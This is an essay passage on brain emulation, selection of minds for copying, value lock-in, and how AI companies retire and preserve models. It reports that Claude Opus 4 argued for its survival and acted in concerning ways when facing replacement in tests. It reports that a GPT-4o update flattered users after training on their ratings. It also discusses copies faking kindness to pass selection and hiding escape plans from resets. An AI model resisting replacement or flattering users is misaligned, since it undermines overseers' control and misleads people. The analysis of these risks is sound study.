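Whether caring minds survive depends more on why care work pays less than on how much less it pays. It may pay less because people who enjoy helping will accept less money. That need not make caring minds rare, since an operator has good reason to copy a nurse who works for low pay, even if that means exploiting her.

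The other likely causes are more threatening. England and colleagues point out that children, sick people and the very old often can't pay for the care they need, so it depends on relatives or taxpayers. Care also benefits some people who pay nothing for it. A good teacher helps her pupils' future employers and neighbours, but a private school can't charge them for this. If an hour of care is worth a total of $5 to everyone it benefits, but a provider can collect only $0.80, a nurse's emulation that costs $1 an hour won't run.

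Care is also hard to measure. Equitable Growth's *Care work as a team sport* compares some jobs to baseball, where statistics measure each player's contribution, and others to football, where the defence's contribution is especially hard to value. It describes low pay in care as the reverse of the high pay similar workers get in finance. Budig and colleagues found that experience raised pay less for graduates in care work than for those elsewhere. An experienced nurse may look after patients better without being able to look after many more of them.

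Caring minds could sometimes benefit when employers can't measure work well. An employer who can't watch a nurse all day has reason to want one who treats patients well when nobody is looking. Hirsch and Manzella suggest that this could push wages up, because employers may pay more to attract and keep good staff. An employer of emulations could test thousands of copies before choosing one, which might favour either minds that really care or minds that are good at passing tests.

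### Kindness, social skill and invention

The pay of nurses can't show whether the market rewards kindness, because having a caring job is different from being a caring person. Judge, Livingston and Hurst (2012) studied personality more directly in *Do Nice Guys—and Gals—Really Finish Last?*, using three American surveys and an experiment. In the surveys, men one standard deviation below average in agreeableness earned about 18% more than men one standard deviation above it, and the gap for women was about 5%. In the experiment, business students were less willing to recommend agreeable men for advancement.

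Agreeable people's lower earnings seem to conflict with Hanson's expectation that most emulations would be agreeable, but wages also depend on how hard people bargain. If an agreeable lawyer does the same work as a disagreeable colleague and asks for less, an investor choosing whom to copy would prefer her. Lower earnings would make agreeable people less attractive to copy only to the extent that they reflect less valuable work, and the surveys don't establish how much of the pay gap is due to that.

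Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, gives a more favourable picture. In his model, workers divide tasks according to what each does best, and social skills make it easier for them to coordinate. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that require a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce, while jobs that involve a lot of mathematics but little interaction shrank by 3.3 points. He also compared two generations of young workers and found that social skills raised pay more in the later one.

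Deming's results could hold even if kindness is poorly rewarded, because a swindler can have excellent social skills. They may also be a poor guide to teams of emulations. Ten copies of one engineer would already know how the others think, so they may need less social skill to work together than ten strangers.

For creativity, the gap between pay and value may be much larger. Using data on productivity and profits from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers through lower prices. At that rate, a digital inventor whose ideas are worth $20 an hour to society would collect $0.44. If she cost $1 an hour to run, she would fail the economic criterion, even though society would gain a net $19 from every hour she worked.

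That figure is an average across the economy and may not apply to any particular inventor. Inventors shouldn't necessarily keep everything, since higher prices would stop some people from using their ideas. But like the research on care, the figure suggests that sellers can charge only for benefits they can withhold. Subsidies could pay for the other benefits, as in Bostrom's proposal, although Budig and colleagues found that public employers and unions also tend to hold down the pay of the best-paid care workers.

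### Selecting hens by the cage

Selecting whole groups is another way to reward traits that help others. Hens in crowded cages often injure or kill one another, and a hen that lays well may do so partly by bullying her neighbours, so choosing the best individual layers can favour aggression. The geneticist William Muir instead housed each family of hens together and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed (*Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*, 1996).

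Within a few generations, yearly deaths in the group cages fell from 68% to 8.8%. The number of eggs per hen originally placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237 a year, largely because more hens survived. An employer who chose which emulations to copy by their team's results could, in principle, favour helpful minds in the same way, since a mind that sabotaged its colleagues would reduce its own chance of being copied.

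We can't conclude from the analogy that this would work. Muir's groups were families, so a hen that helped a cage mate was helping a relative that shared many of her genes. A team of emulations from different lineages would lack that connection. Muir also controlled which hens bred and judged them by results that were easy to count, but much of the value of care and creativity is hard to count. Gentleness in hens is also only very distantly comparable to kindness in people, and an emulation, unlike a hen, might learn the selection rules and pretend to be kind until it had been selected.

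## Would early choices become permanent?

If competition spreads minds that few people would have chosen, later generations might still be able to replace them. The danger is much greater with lock-in, when an early choice is impossible or prohibitively difficult to reverse. Dominance is different from lock-in, because a lineage can become very common and still be replaceable.

Suppose two lineages start with equal numbers, and each month one of them multiplies by a factor 3% larger than the other does. If the slower lineage doubles in a month, the faster one becomes 2.06 times as large. After ten years, or 120 months, the faster lineage outnumbers the slower by

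1.03¹²⁰ ≈ 35 to 1.

The leading lineage then makes up about 97% of the two together. But a better competitor could still reverse this. A new lineage that grew 3% faster than the leader each month could close a 35-to-1 gap in another ten years. With a 10% monthly advantage, a single copy could overtake a billion rivals in about 18 years.

Newcomers can catch up only if they can get hardware. If growth stopped after ten years and every lineage kept the machines it had, the ratio of 35 to 1 might last indefinitely. The leading lineage could also take control of the police and shut down rivals while they were still small.

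Some early choices might last even though someone could easily reverse them. For example, a ruler may be free to step down at any time but certain never to do so. To cover such cases, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research group Forethought, define a feature of the future as locked in when far fewer outcomes for it remain likely than before.

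### Copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how a lineage might gain this kind of control. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's aims.

An accountant's emulation might work best in the first hour after a good night's sleep. Her operator could save her state at the start of that hour and run a new copy from it for every short job. When a job is done, the operator would delete the copy and use the hardware for another. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer job, a copy could first learn the background, and the operator could then save a new state that includes it.

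Deletion would also let an operator experiment cheaply. It could teach a million copies in different ways, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Most people would try to escape this, but members of a superorganism would go along with it. In a market where a 3% advantage can win a whole trade, a superorganism several times as productive as other emulations would leave them unable to pay for their hardware.

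Shulman doesn't think people would have to be very unusual to accept deletion. Some believe that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so they would treat deletion as mere forgetting, as Hanson also expects. Shulman cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive if a machine destroys their body and builds a copy elsewhere. He acknowledges that the survey didn't ask about sibling copies that already exist. Others might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do.

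War could also favour superorganisms. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other completely by striking first, but only by losing 90% of its own population. Ordinary people in the attacking power would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members once it had built new hardware, so it might be much more willing to attack.

### Government by saved copies

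A ruler's successors and officials may develop goals that differ from the ruler's, which is one form of value drift. Shulman's superorganisms could prevent this by replacing each member, after a short period of work, with a fresh copy of the same saved state. A government could test one official exhaustively, then staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies, perhaps assigning one to watch each resident. Shulman points out that the same method could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime.

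It could also make treaties easier to enforce. Two countries that distrust each other could send joint teams of inspectors that include copies from each side's ruling lineage. Limiting the inspectors to short, public messages would make it hard for them to hide codes, and regularly resetting them would erase any military secrets they had learned. Shulman thinks enough agreements like this could produce a singleton. A singleton could stop competition from eroding what people value, which Bostrom fears, but it might itself have terrible values.

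He concludes that we might do best to make early emulations benevolent through careful selection, testing and cultivation, since they could become the templates for whatever follows. A project would have to select for benevolence deliberately, because other pressures would favour different traits. If scanning destroys the brain, healthy volunteers will tend to be people who accept high risks. Experiments on copies will attract people who aren't horrified by the thought of damaged versions of themselves.

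Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Parts of one brain share values more closely than members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. When copies adapt to different tasks, it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind. An operator who keeps returning to a single version therefore loses innovation, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each task than a copy that specializes in it. Human minds have also evolved over a long time to work in loyal teams, so Hanson suspects that making them more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

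Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman describes. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. This would select for people who accept such deals peacefully, but they wouldn't need to be devoted to their lineage. Hanson accepts that many workers would be copies of one highly trained emulation and would find it a little easier to cooperate, but he sees no reason why this should lead to a single group running the world.

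Hanson's argument is strong against the claim that superorganisms would win most markets, but weaker against the danger of a government staffed by saved copies. A regime that already controls the hardware only needs police who are good enough to stop a rebellion, even if they aren't the most innovative. Hanson also forecasts vast numbers of short-lived copies that accept their end, so he and Shulman disagree mainly about how much else those copies would need to have in common.

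### One admirable mind, reset every hour

If saved copies can govern, the safest plan may be to copy one exceptionally good person. In one thought experiment, someone emulates a "Gandhi-Einstein", a brilliant scientist with outstanding ethics, and runs the emulation at very high speed with the mission of taking over the world for everyone's good. The operator resets the scientist to the original state after every subjective hour, and the scientist can pass information to the next run only in a virtual book.

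The resets are there because power often corrupts people, and a thoughtful person in calm surroundings will rarely change their values in an hour. *First human upload as AI Nanny* describes a related proposal, in which a human upload might be the first powerful AI and prevent anyone from building a dangerous one.

The book soon becomes too long. Suppose the scientist reads a page a minute and each run adds one page. After 60 runs, reading the book takes the whole hour. At a thousand times human speed, those 60 runs take less than four minutes. Shorter summaries would leave more time for work, but the scientist would have to trust notes by earlier runs that are no longer there to answer questions. The plans in the book could gradually go wrong even though every reader starts with the same values.

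Even very rare failures would add up. At the same speed, a year contains almost nine million subjective hours. If the scientist decides to resist the resets in one hour in a million, and hides an escape plan in the book, this will happen about nine times a year.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest reducing random drift by asking many AI systems to judge a question independently and following the majority. If nine copies each have an independent 10% chance of going astray, the majority will go wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But the copies share any flaw in the scientist they were copied from, so if there is a 10% chance that the scientist was a bad choice, voting leaves that risk at 10%.

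Even a good person might not want what everyone else wants. *3. Uploading* points out that uploads aren't aligned with humans, or with one another, because humans aren't aligned with one another. The scientist might mean well and still impose a way of life that billions of people hate.

Resets also prevent moral learning. In a discussion of *A world of competing human emulations*, one participant expected a sped-up copy of himself to diverge from him, because his own values had changed in ten years. Another replied that people usually endorse how their values change. An admirable person from 1750 who was reset every hour might never come to see what was wrong with slavery.

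The scientist may volunteer gladly, but if each reset is a death, the plan kills millions of people a year, all with the same memories. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds, and perhaps for some AI systems. The operator also has to be trustworthy, since anyone who can restore the saved state can probably edit or replace it.

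Resetting makes more sense for a narrow job than for governing the world. A weapons inspector needs few notes from the previous visit, and inspectors from other lineages can check the result. Resets take away the long memory and the ability to learn from mistakes that governing the world requires.

### How a whole society might stay the same

*AGI and Lock-in* considers a more general way to keep values stable. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years, but they don't predict that anyone will build such an institution.

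First, the institution would have to remember its original purpose. A written law may be unclear in cases its drafters never imagined, but a stored mind could answer questions about those cases. The institution could protect its data by keeping several copies. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in a particular bit, the chance that at least two have that bit wrong is about three in a trillion.

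The institution would then need loyal staff. Human officials have their own ambitions, but AI systems might be designed to share the institution's goals. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier for an institution that already dominated the world, because it could forbid rival AI systems and use slow, expensive methods to check its own.

Even loyal systems might drift as they learned about the world. To guard against this, the institution could start several copies of an original mind for each important decision, present the facts to each in a different order and let them discuss the answer. It could also store copies of the information it needed in many places, so that no local disaster could destroy them all. It could watch the population closely enough to stop anyone from building a rival. Finnveden and colleagues are more confident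 about storing information and keeping out rivals than about keeping systems loyal and preventing drift.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes several ways people could keep control. He imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. A later regime might not need secret police, because it could design citizens who liked it. Individuals could also make their own beliefs permanent, as a religious zealot might by making their faith immune to evidence.

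Lock-in can also happen without a dictator. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first groups to claim them could keep them indefinitely. Parents and companies might each choose to create minds that share the morality of their time, which would remove one way moral views have changed between generations.

MacAskill also argues that a short period of control could grow into a permanent one. A government that is secure for ten years might use them to secure the next 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether control becomes permanent depends on how fast the risk of losing it declines. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period. If the chance stays at 10% in every later period, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, and it will eventually lose power. If the chance halves each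 period, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power.

MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, not one derived from data.

### Why stability may be harder than it looks

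Hanson criticised MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He noted that cities, clubs and firms can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as bodies do, but it still "rots" and needs changes to keep working. He also thought MacAskill was too quick to assume that one power would take over the world. Even if one did, he expects it to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, though that wouldn't help people living under it before then.

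Living longer may also matter less than Stalin's case suggests. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Dictators also lose power to coups, revolutions and invasions. To last, a regime would have to remove these dangers too, and copying the dictator into every important post would do more to prevent them than keeping him alive.

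Hanson's examples don't rule out much more stable institutions, since no firm has been able to consult a saved copy of its founder. His objection about takeover is harder to answer. *AGI and Lock-in* explains how a dominant institution could stay dominant, but someone would first have to create one, and powerful countries would have strong reasons to resist. A lineage with 97% of the jobs wouldn't necessarily have any political power.

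Stability might also require great sacrifices. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an institution may have to avoid some philosophical arguments, or even halt all technological progress, to be sure that its values never change. A ruler who wanted a rich and creative civilisation might not accept those limits. If careful moral reasoning eventually leads everyone to similar conclusions, only institutions that refuse to think about certain questions could keep very different values.

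A philosophical review, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), makes a different criticism, that MacAskill treats technology as a determining cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that could prevent empire and sustain a variety of cultures. Whether saved copies led to a permanent government would depend partly on who was allowed to own them and whether courts and rival powers could check that owner.

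MacAskill wants institutions to protect a plurality of values, and accepts that people may need to lock in a few rules to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson thinks this could backfire, because a central power strong enough to limit competition between values could itself fix them forever. Spreading the protection among many independent bodies would reduce that danger, but they might struggle to stop a fast-growing lineage.

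### Preserving widely and copying cautiously

If some early choices might last, that is a good reason to delay those that can wait. Someone who decides not to run a stored scan can change their mind 50 years later, but if nobody preserves a dying person's brain, its structure decays and no later decision can bring that person back.

A project that is unsure whom to run doesn't have to choose whom to preserve. Suppose it has 100 dying volunteers and preserves only the ten it considers most caring. If its test of character turns out to be poor, nothing can be done for the other 90. If it preserves all 100 but runs only ten, people with a better test, or with no wish to rank anyone, can still run the rest later.

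The same reasoning applies to doubts about whether a preserved person would survive. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an essay from the Brain Preservation Foundation, imagines a dying person who gets no clear guidance on preservation from a religious spouse or from popular articles about consciousness. Preservation would leave the question open for later philosophers and scientists, while refusing it out of doubt has the same result as deciding that the answer is no.

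Copying a mind is much harder to undo than storing one, so it is far easier to wait before copying than to decide later what to do with the copies. An operator could delete a million copies in seconds, but they would already be minds with lives of their own. Pausing them would do less harm, if someone paid for storage and eventually restarted them. By then, the copies might also own property or vote, and could oppose any rule that threatened their lineage.

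Waiting has drawbacks. A stored person doesn't experience the delay, but their relatives may die in the meantime. An archive with a 1% chance of failing each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century, compared with about 90% if the yearly risk is 0.1%. Storage also takes money that could help patients who are alive now. Hanson's warning that delay would speed up the first wave of copying applies here too.

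Even if preservation is widespread, no one should be preserved without their consent. If the process has to begin within minutes of cardiac arrest, the patient will be unconscious, so people would have to decide in advance. They might agree to storage without agreeing to whatever a future owner wants to do with them.

*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of fiction, imagines a more detailed form of consent. LoadBear, a stored mind who is eager to run, sets out the terms on which others may run him. Anyone editing him while he is running needs his permission, or confirmation from a recognised third party that the edit is legally justified as the least bad option. He also allows some experiments in building a new version from his raw data. These terms would protect him only where someone enforced them, and nobody can foresee every way their mind might be used a century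 ahead.

Misuse is the strongest argument against storing scans. A thief could secretly run a stolen scan and make any number of copies, and the owner could never be sure of getting every file back. Leaving a brain unpreserved means losing the person, but it also prevents anyone from torturing copies of them. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 scans, and there is a 1% chance that a thief steals them, makes 1,000 copies of each person and mistreats them all. The expected number of victims is 10,000, ten times the number of people the archive was meant to save.

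The risk that a thief could run a stored mind is much lower for a preserved brain that nobody has scanned. The thief would first have to map the whole brain, which nobody can do today. A fire or a failed freezer could destroy the only copy, whereas a scan can have backups, but for now it still seems safer to preserve brains and put off scanning them. A stored AI model lacks this protection because it is already a file that a thief with suitable hardware could run.

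An archive also preserves choices for whoever controls it later. If a dictator controls it, a wide variety of stored minds may make it easier to find a loyal one to copy. Independent archives in several countries would make it harder for one ruler to control them all, though each extra copy of a scan would give thieves another target.

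## How AI companies decide which models to keep

AI companies already choose which of their systems to store, run and replace. Retiring an old model is the closest thing today to deciding which digital minds keep running, though people dispute whether these systems are minds. Anthropic says it is uncertain about the moral status of its Claude models, and many people see retiring a chatbot as no different from discontinuing any other software.

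A company can keep a model in three ways. It can store the weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. It can keep the model available, which means reserving hardware to answer requests. Or it can build the model's traits into a successor, which may be just as warm or imaginative but is a different model.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. VentureBeat reported that users were dismayed. According to TechBriefly (2026), OpenAI quickly restored the model for paying users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement.

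OpenAI (2026) later said that some customers on its Plus and Pro plans had asked for GPT-4o back. They wanted more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. So they were asking for something close to creativity and care, or at least for a model that seemed creative and caring.

OpenAI kept the model for about another six months. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models now had the improvements users had wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI let business customers use the model in their custom chatbots until April 3.

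The 0.1% figure may understate how much people wanted the model. Only paying customers could choose it, so if the figure counts everyone and one user in 20 paid, about 2% of those with access chose it each day. Even 0.1% of 100 million people is 100,000. Some of them campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* links the campaign to worries about accessibility. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the campaign itself was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

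GPT-4o lasted longer in the API, the interface developers use to build models into their own products. In August 2025 OpenAI had no plans to retire older models there. By November 2026 it had plans to do so, and TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists January 14, 2027 as the retirement date for the remaining versions of GPT-4o. GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o, was due to be retired from the API earlier, on December 11, 2026.

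OpenAI says what it learned from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which give more help with creative ideas and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. But it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after retiring GPT-4o. When successors are replaced this quickly, a trait lasts only if the company chooses it again each time it trains a new model.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o's retirement doesn't mention storing the model's weights. OpenAI tells developers that a model in "shutdown" no longer accepts requests through the standard API, and this definition leaves open whether the company keeps a copy.

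### How selecting for approval produces flattery

OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o much faster. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

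Part of the cause was how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

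Suppose a man asks an AI model whether he should put his savings into a friend's restaurant. One response points out that the business plan leaves out the rent. Another praises his courage and tells him to trust his instincts. He prefers the second and gives it a thumbs-up, long before he can find out whether the restaurant will fail. Training the model on his rating makes it more likely to praise the next person who asks for advice.

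The balance between the signals decides which response wins. Say that careful reviewers would give the honest response 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users would give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' approval makes up a share *a* of the total score, then

honest response = 0.8 − 0.3*a*

flattering response = 0.5 + 0.4*a*.

The honest response scores higher until *a* reaches about 43%. Above that, training favours flattery, even though nobody asked for it and the reviewers haven't changed their minds.

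Kindness and flattery are hard to tell apart in most conversations because they often lead to the same words. Someone whose dog has died will probably welcome sympathy whatever produced it. The difference appears when the helpful response is one the user doesn't want to hear, which is also when the user's approval is most misleading. A person who fakes kindness to be chosen for emulation has to do so deliberately, but a model can come to seem caring just because training rewarded whatever people liked.

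Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it was a poor way to catch a fault that those ratings had helped to cause. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

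OpenAI then promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if users in a trial liked the model. This is a limited form of the character criterion, since it rules out some models without ranking the rest.

By August, when users asked for GPT-4o back, OpenAI had already replaced the flattering April update with an earlier version that it said gave more balanced responses, so those users weren't necessarily missing flattery. But staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the earlier version may have been flattering too. The requests show that users valued the model's warmth, but not whether it was good for them.

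### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it uses heavily inside the company from then on. Anthropic calls this a small, low-cost step that avoids "irreversibly closing any doors". The same argument is made for preserving a brain before deciding whether to run it. The promise doesn't settle what would happen to the weights if Anthropic went bankrupt.

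Anthropic named four drawbacks of retiring models. Users lose a model they value, researchers can no longer study it, and the model might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic considers the most speculative concern. The fourth drawback is that models may act unsafely to avoid being replaced. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the test left it no other option, it did things that Anthropic found concerning. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less threatening will give models less reason to behave this way.

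Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use, and records any preferences it has about future models. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had grown attached to particular models, and Anthropic provided both. These requests were easy to meet, and the company didn't promise to act on later models' requests.

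Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number. Its *Model deprecations* lists six models that it retired from its own API between February and August 2026. They include Claude Opus 4, the model that had argued for its survival, and Opus 4.1, which was retired exactly a year after the date in its version name. A seventh model, Sonnet 4.5, was due to follow on November 30. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again someday but hasn't set a date.

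### The exception for Claude Opus 3

Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it released in March 2024. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but announced the next month that paying subscribers could still use it and that developers could apply for access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the model's character as a reason. It describes the model as authentic, honest, emotionally sensitive and playful, and says users found its "depth of care for the world" compelling.

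The same post also says that Opus 3 was interesting to study and that many users loved it. The Decoder attributed the exception to the model's popularity. Popularity and character are hard to separate as explanations, because people liked the model for its character. Anthropic's treatment of an admirable model that nobody used would be more revealing. OpenAI's April update is closer to the opposite case, because it did well with users in a trial but the company withdrew it over its behaviour.

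In its retirement interview, Opus 3 said it was at peace with retiring but hoped its "spark" would endure in some form to guide later models. It also said it was interested in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and planned to post weekly essays by the model for at least three months. Staff would review the essays but not edit them, and rarely veto any. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

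Anthropic has kept Opus 3 available, but its successors don't necessarily share its traits. Anthropic recommends that developers replace it with Claude Opus 4.8. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes that model as more focused on tasks at the expense of whimsy and curiosity, two of the qualities people liked in Opus 3. He thinks the change probably has advantages and may come from efforts to make the model more honest and less prone to mistakes. If so, an AI company can lose one valued trait while trying to strengthen another.

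### What can a retirement interview reveal?

Anthropic acknowledges that the context of an interview and the model's trust in the company can bias the model's answers. Anthropic also wants to train models to view retirement more positively, so a calm answer about retirement may show only that the training worked. Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them.

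Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for the research lab Anima Labs, strongly objects to how AI companies retire models. Starlight reports that many older Claude models are averse to being retired and that newer ones are much less so, and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. They might instead have no aversion to retirement, or have learned not to express one. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from a model's answers alone.

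### Other developers and models that anyone can run

When Anthropic announced its commitments, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that they went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. This is one commentator's impression, and other companies could be storing their old weights without announcing it.

Google differs from OpenAI and Anthropic mainly in how it handles requests for retired models. Requests to a retired OpenAI or Anthropic model fail, but Google was due to start automatically sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models on December 1, 2026. Rerouting keeps a customer's software working, but the customer may not notice that a different model is answering.

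Companies don't make all of these decisions alone. In June 2026 the US government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). If a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor anyone else can easily retire the model, because people can run it on their own machines. Publishing the weights gives a model its best chance of staying available, but the developer gives up control over what people do with the copies.

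### Why a model that pays for itself may still go

OpenAI's reasons for retiring models are mostly demand and convenience. In May 2026 OpenAI said it was retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT because few people used them and it wanted to serve its newest models better. In an email to developers, reproduced in the forum post *Deprecation notice*, it said it was retiring a set of models from its API for reliability and to make choosing a model simpler.

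A company can gain by retiring a little-used model even if the model's subscriptions cover its running costs. Suppose an old model costs $30,000 a month to run and has 2,000 users who each pay $20 a month. They bring in $40,000, so the model seems to earn $10,000 a month. But if the company retires it, 1,800 of those subscribers might stay and use a newer model, which can serve them for an extra $5,000 a month. The company would lose $4,000 in subscriptions and save a net $25,000 in running costs, so it would be $21,000 a month better off.

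In the competitive market that Hanson describes, someone else would take over the old model for the $10,000 profit, but nobody can do this if the developer keeps the weights secret. Customers then have to accept the replacement, even when it costs more. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for the text a customer sends and 2.5 times as much for the text the model writes. These retirements are therefore weak evidence of what open competition would preserve, and better evidence of what a single owner does when it controls both the old mind and its replacement.

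The three ways of keeping a model also differ greatly in cost, which helps explain why companies are readier to promise some than others:

| Case | Storing the weights | Keeping it available | Building its traits into successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No promise in the retirement announcement | Left ChatGPT in 2026; due to leave the API in January 2027 | OpenAI says users' feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 |
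| April 2025 update to GPT-4o | No promise in OpenAI's account | Withdrawn within days | OpenAI set out to remove the flattery |
| Claude Opus 3 | Promised for at least the company's lifetime | Open to paying subscribers, and to developers on request | No specific promise |
| Claude models retired later in 2026 | Same promise | Retired from Anthropic's API, with a hope of later return | No specific promise |

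### Why emulated people would be different

An emulated person would have much more at stake in these choices. OpenAI could reasonably tell GPT-4o's users that newer models now offered the warmth they wanted, because they were asking for a service. If an operator shut down an emulated nurse and replaced her with another who was just as kind, the patients might be equally well cared for, but the first nurse would still have lost her future.

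Storing an emulation would also differ from storing a model. A company that keeps Opus 3's weights can restart exactly the model it retired, since ordinary conversations don't change the weights. An emulation changes as it lives. If an operator kept only the original scan of a nurse whose emulation had been running for 20 years, it would lose everything she had learned since the scan and her memories of everyone she had met. To preserve her, the operator would have to save her current state, along with that of every copy whose life had taken a different course.

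A retirement interview also cannot stand in for a person's consent. The nurse could have set terms before anyone scanned her, and people who knew her could say whether her later answers sounded like her. An AI model has no life before its training to compare with what it says afterwards. But an operator who could edit the nurse's mind could make her content to be shut down, and her agreement would then be no better evidence than a model's.

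## Who should decide

An AI company that owns both a model and its hardware can decide on its own what happens to the model. Few people would want anyone to have that much power over an emulated person, but if owners shouldn't decide, someone else has to. Each possible chooser has some claim to the job and would tend to favour certain minds.

| Who decides | Minds they would tend to choose | What gives them standing | How they could fail |
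|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers and owners of computing power | Those whose work earns more than it costs | They pay for the hardware | They overlook anyone who can't pay |
| Each person, for themselves | People who want copies and can afford them | It is their own brain | The keenest copiers fill the population |
| Expert panels | Those who do well on the panel's tests | Knowledge of the technology or of people | They mistake people like themselves for good people |
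| Elected governments | Those whom voters like or officials find useful | Voters can remove them | Majorities neglect minorities, and copying changes who the majority is |
| A world authority | Those who fit its founders' values | Only it can enforce a rule everywhere | Nobody outside it can correct its mistakes |
| Digital minds already running | Minds like their own | They have to live with the results | The earliest ones shut out everyone else |

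Paying for hardware gives an owner some say over what runs on it, as owning a house gives a landlord some say over who moves in. But a landlord has no right to decide whether a tenant lives, and permanently shutting down a running mind may be equivalent to killing a tenant. People have a strong claim to decide whether their own brain is scanned, but a weaker claim to decide how many copies of themselves to run, because running many copies affects other people. Alice's neighbours may hardly notice if she runs two copies of herself, but running two billion would change everyone's wages.

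### Access to preservation today

Most people who want to be preserved currently have to arrange it themselves. Cryonics organisations, such as Alcor and the Cryonics Institute in the United States, store a few hundred people at very low temperatures. Most of them joined and arranged payment while they were alive, often through life insurance. Staff can't begin preserving a person until that person is legally dead, and the law then no longer treats them as a patient with rights. The organisations agree to store people but can't promise to revive them.

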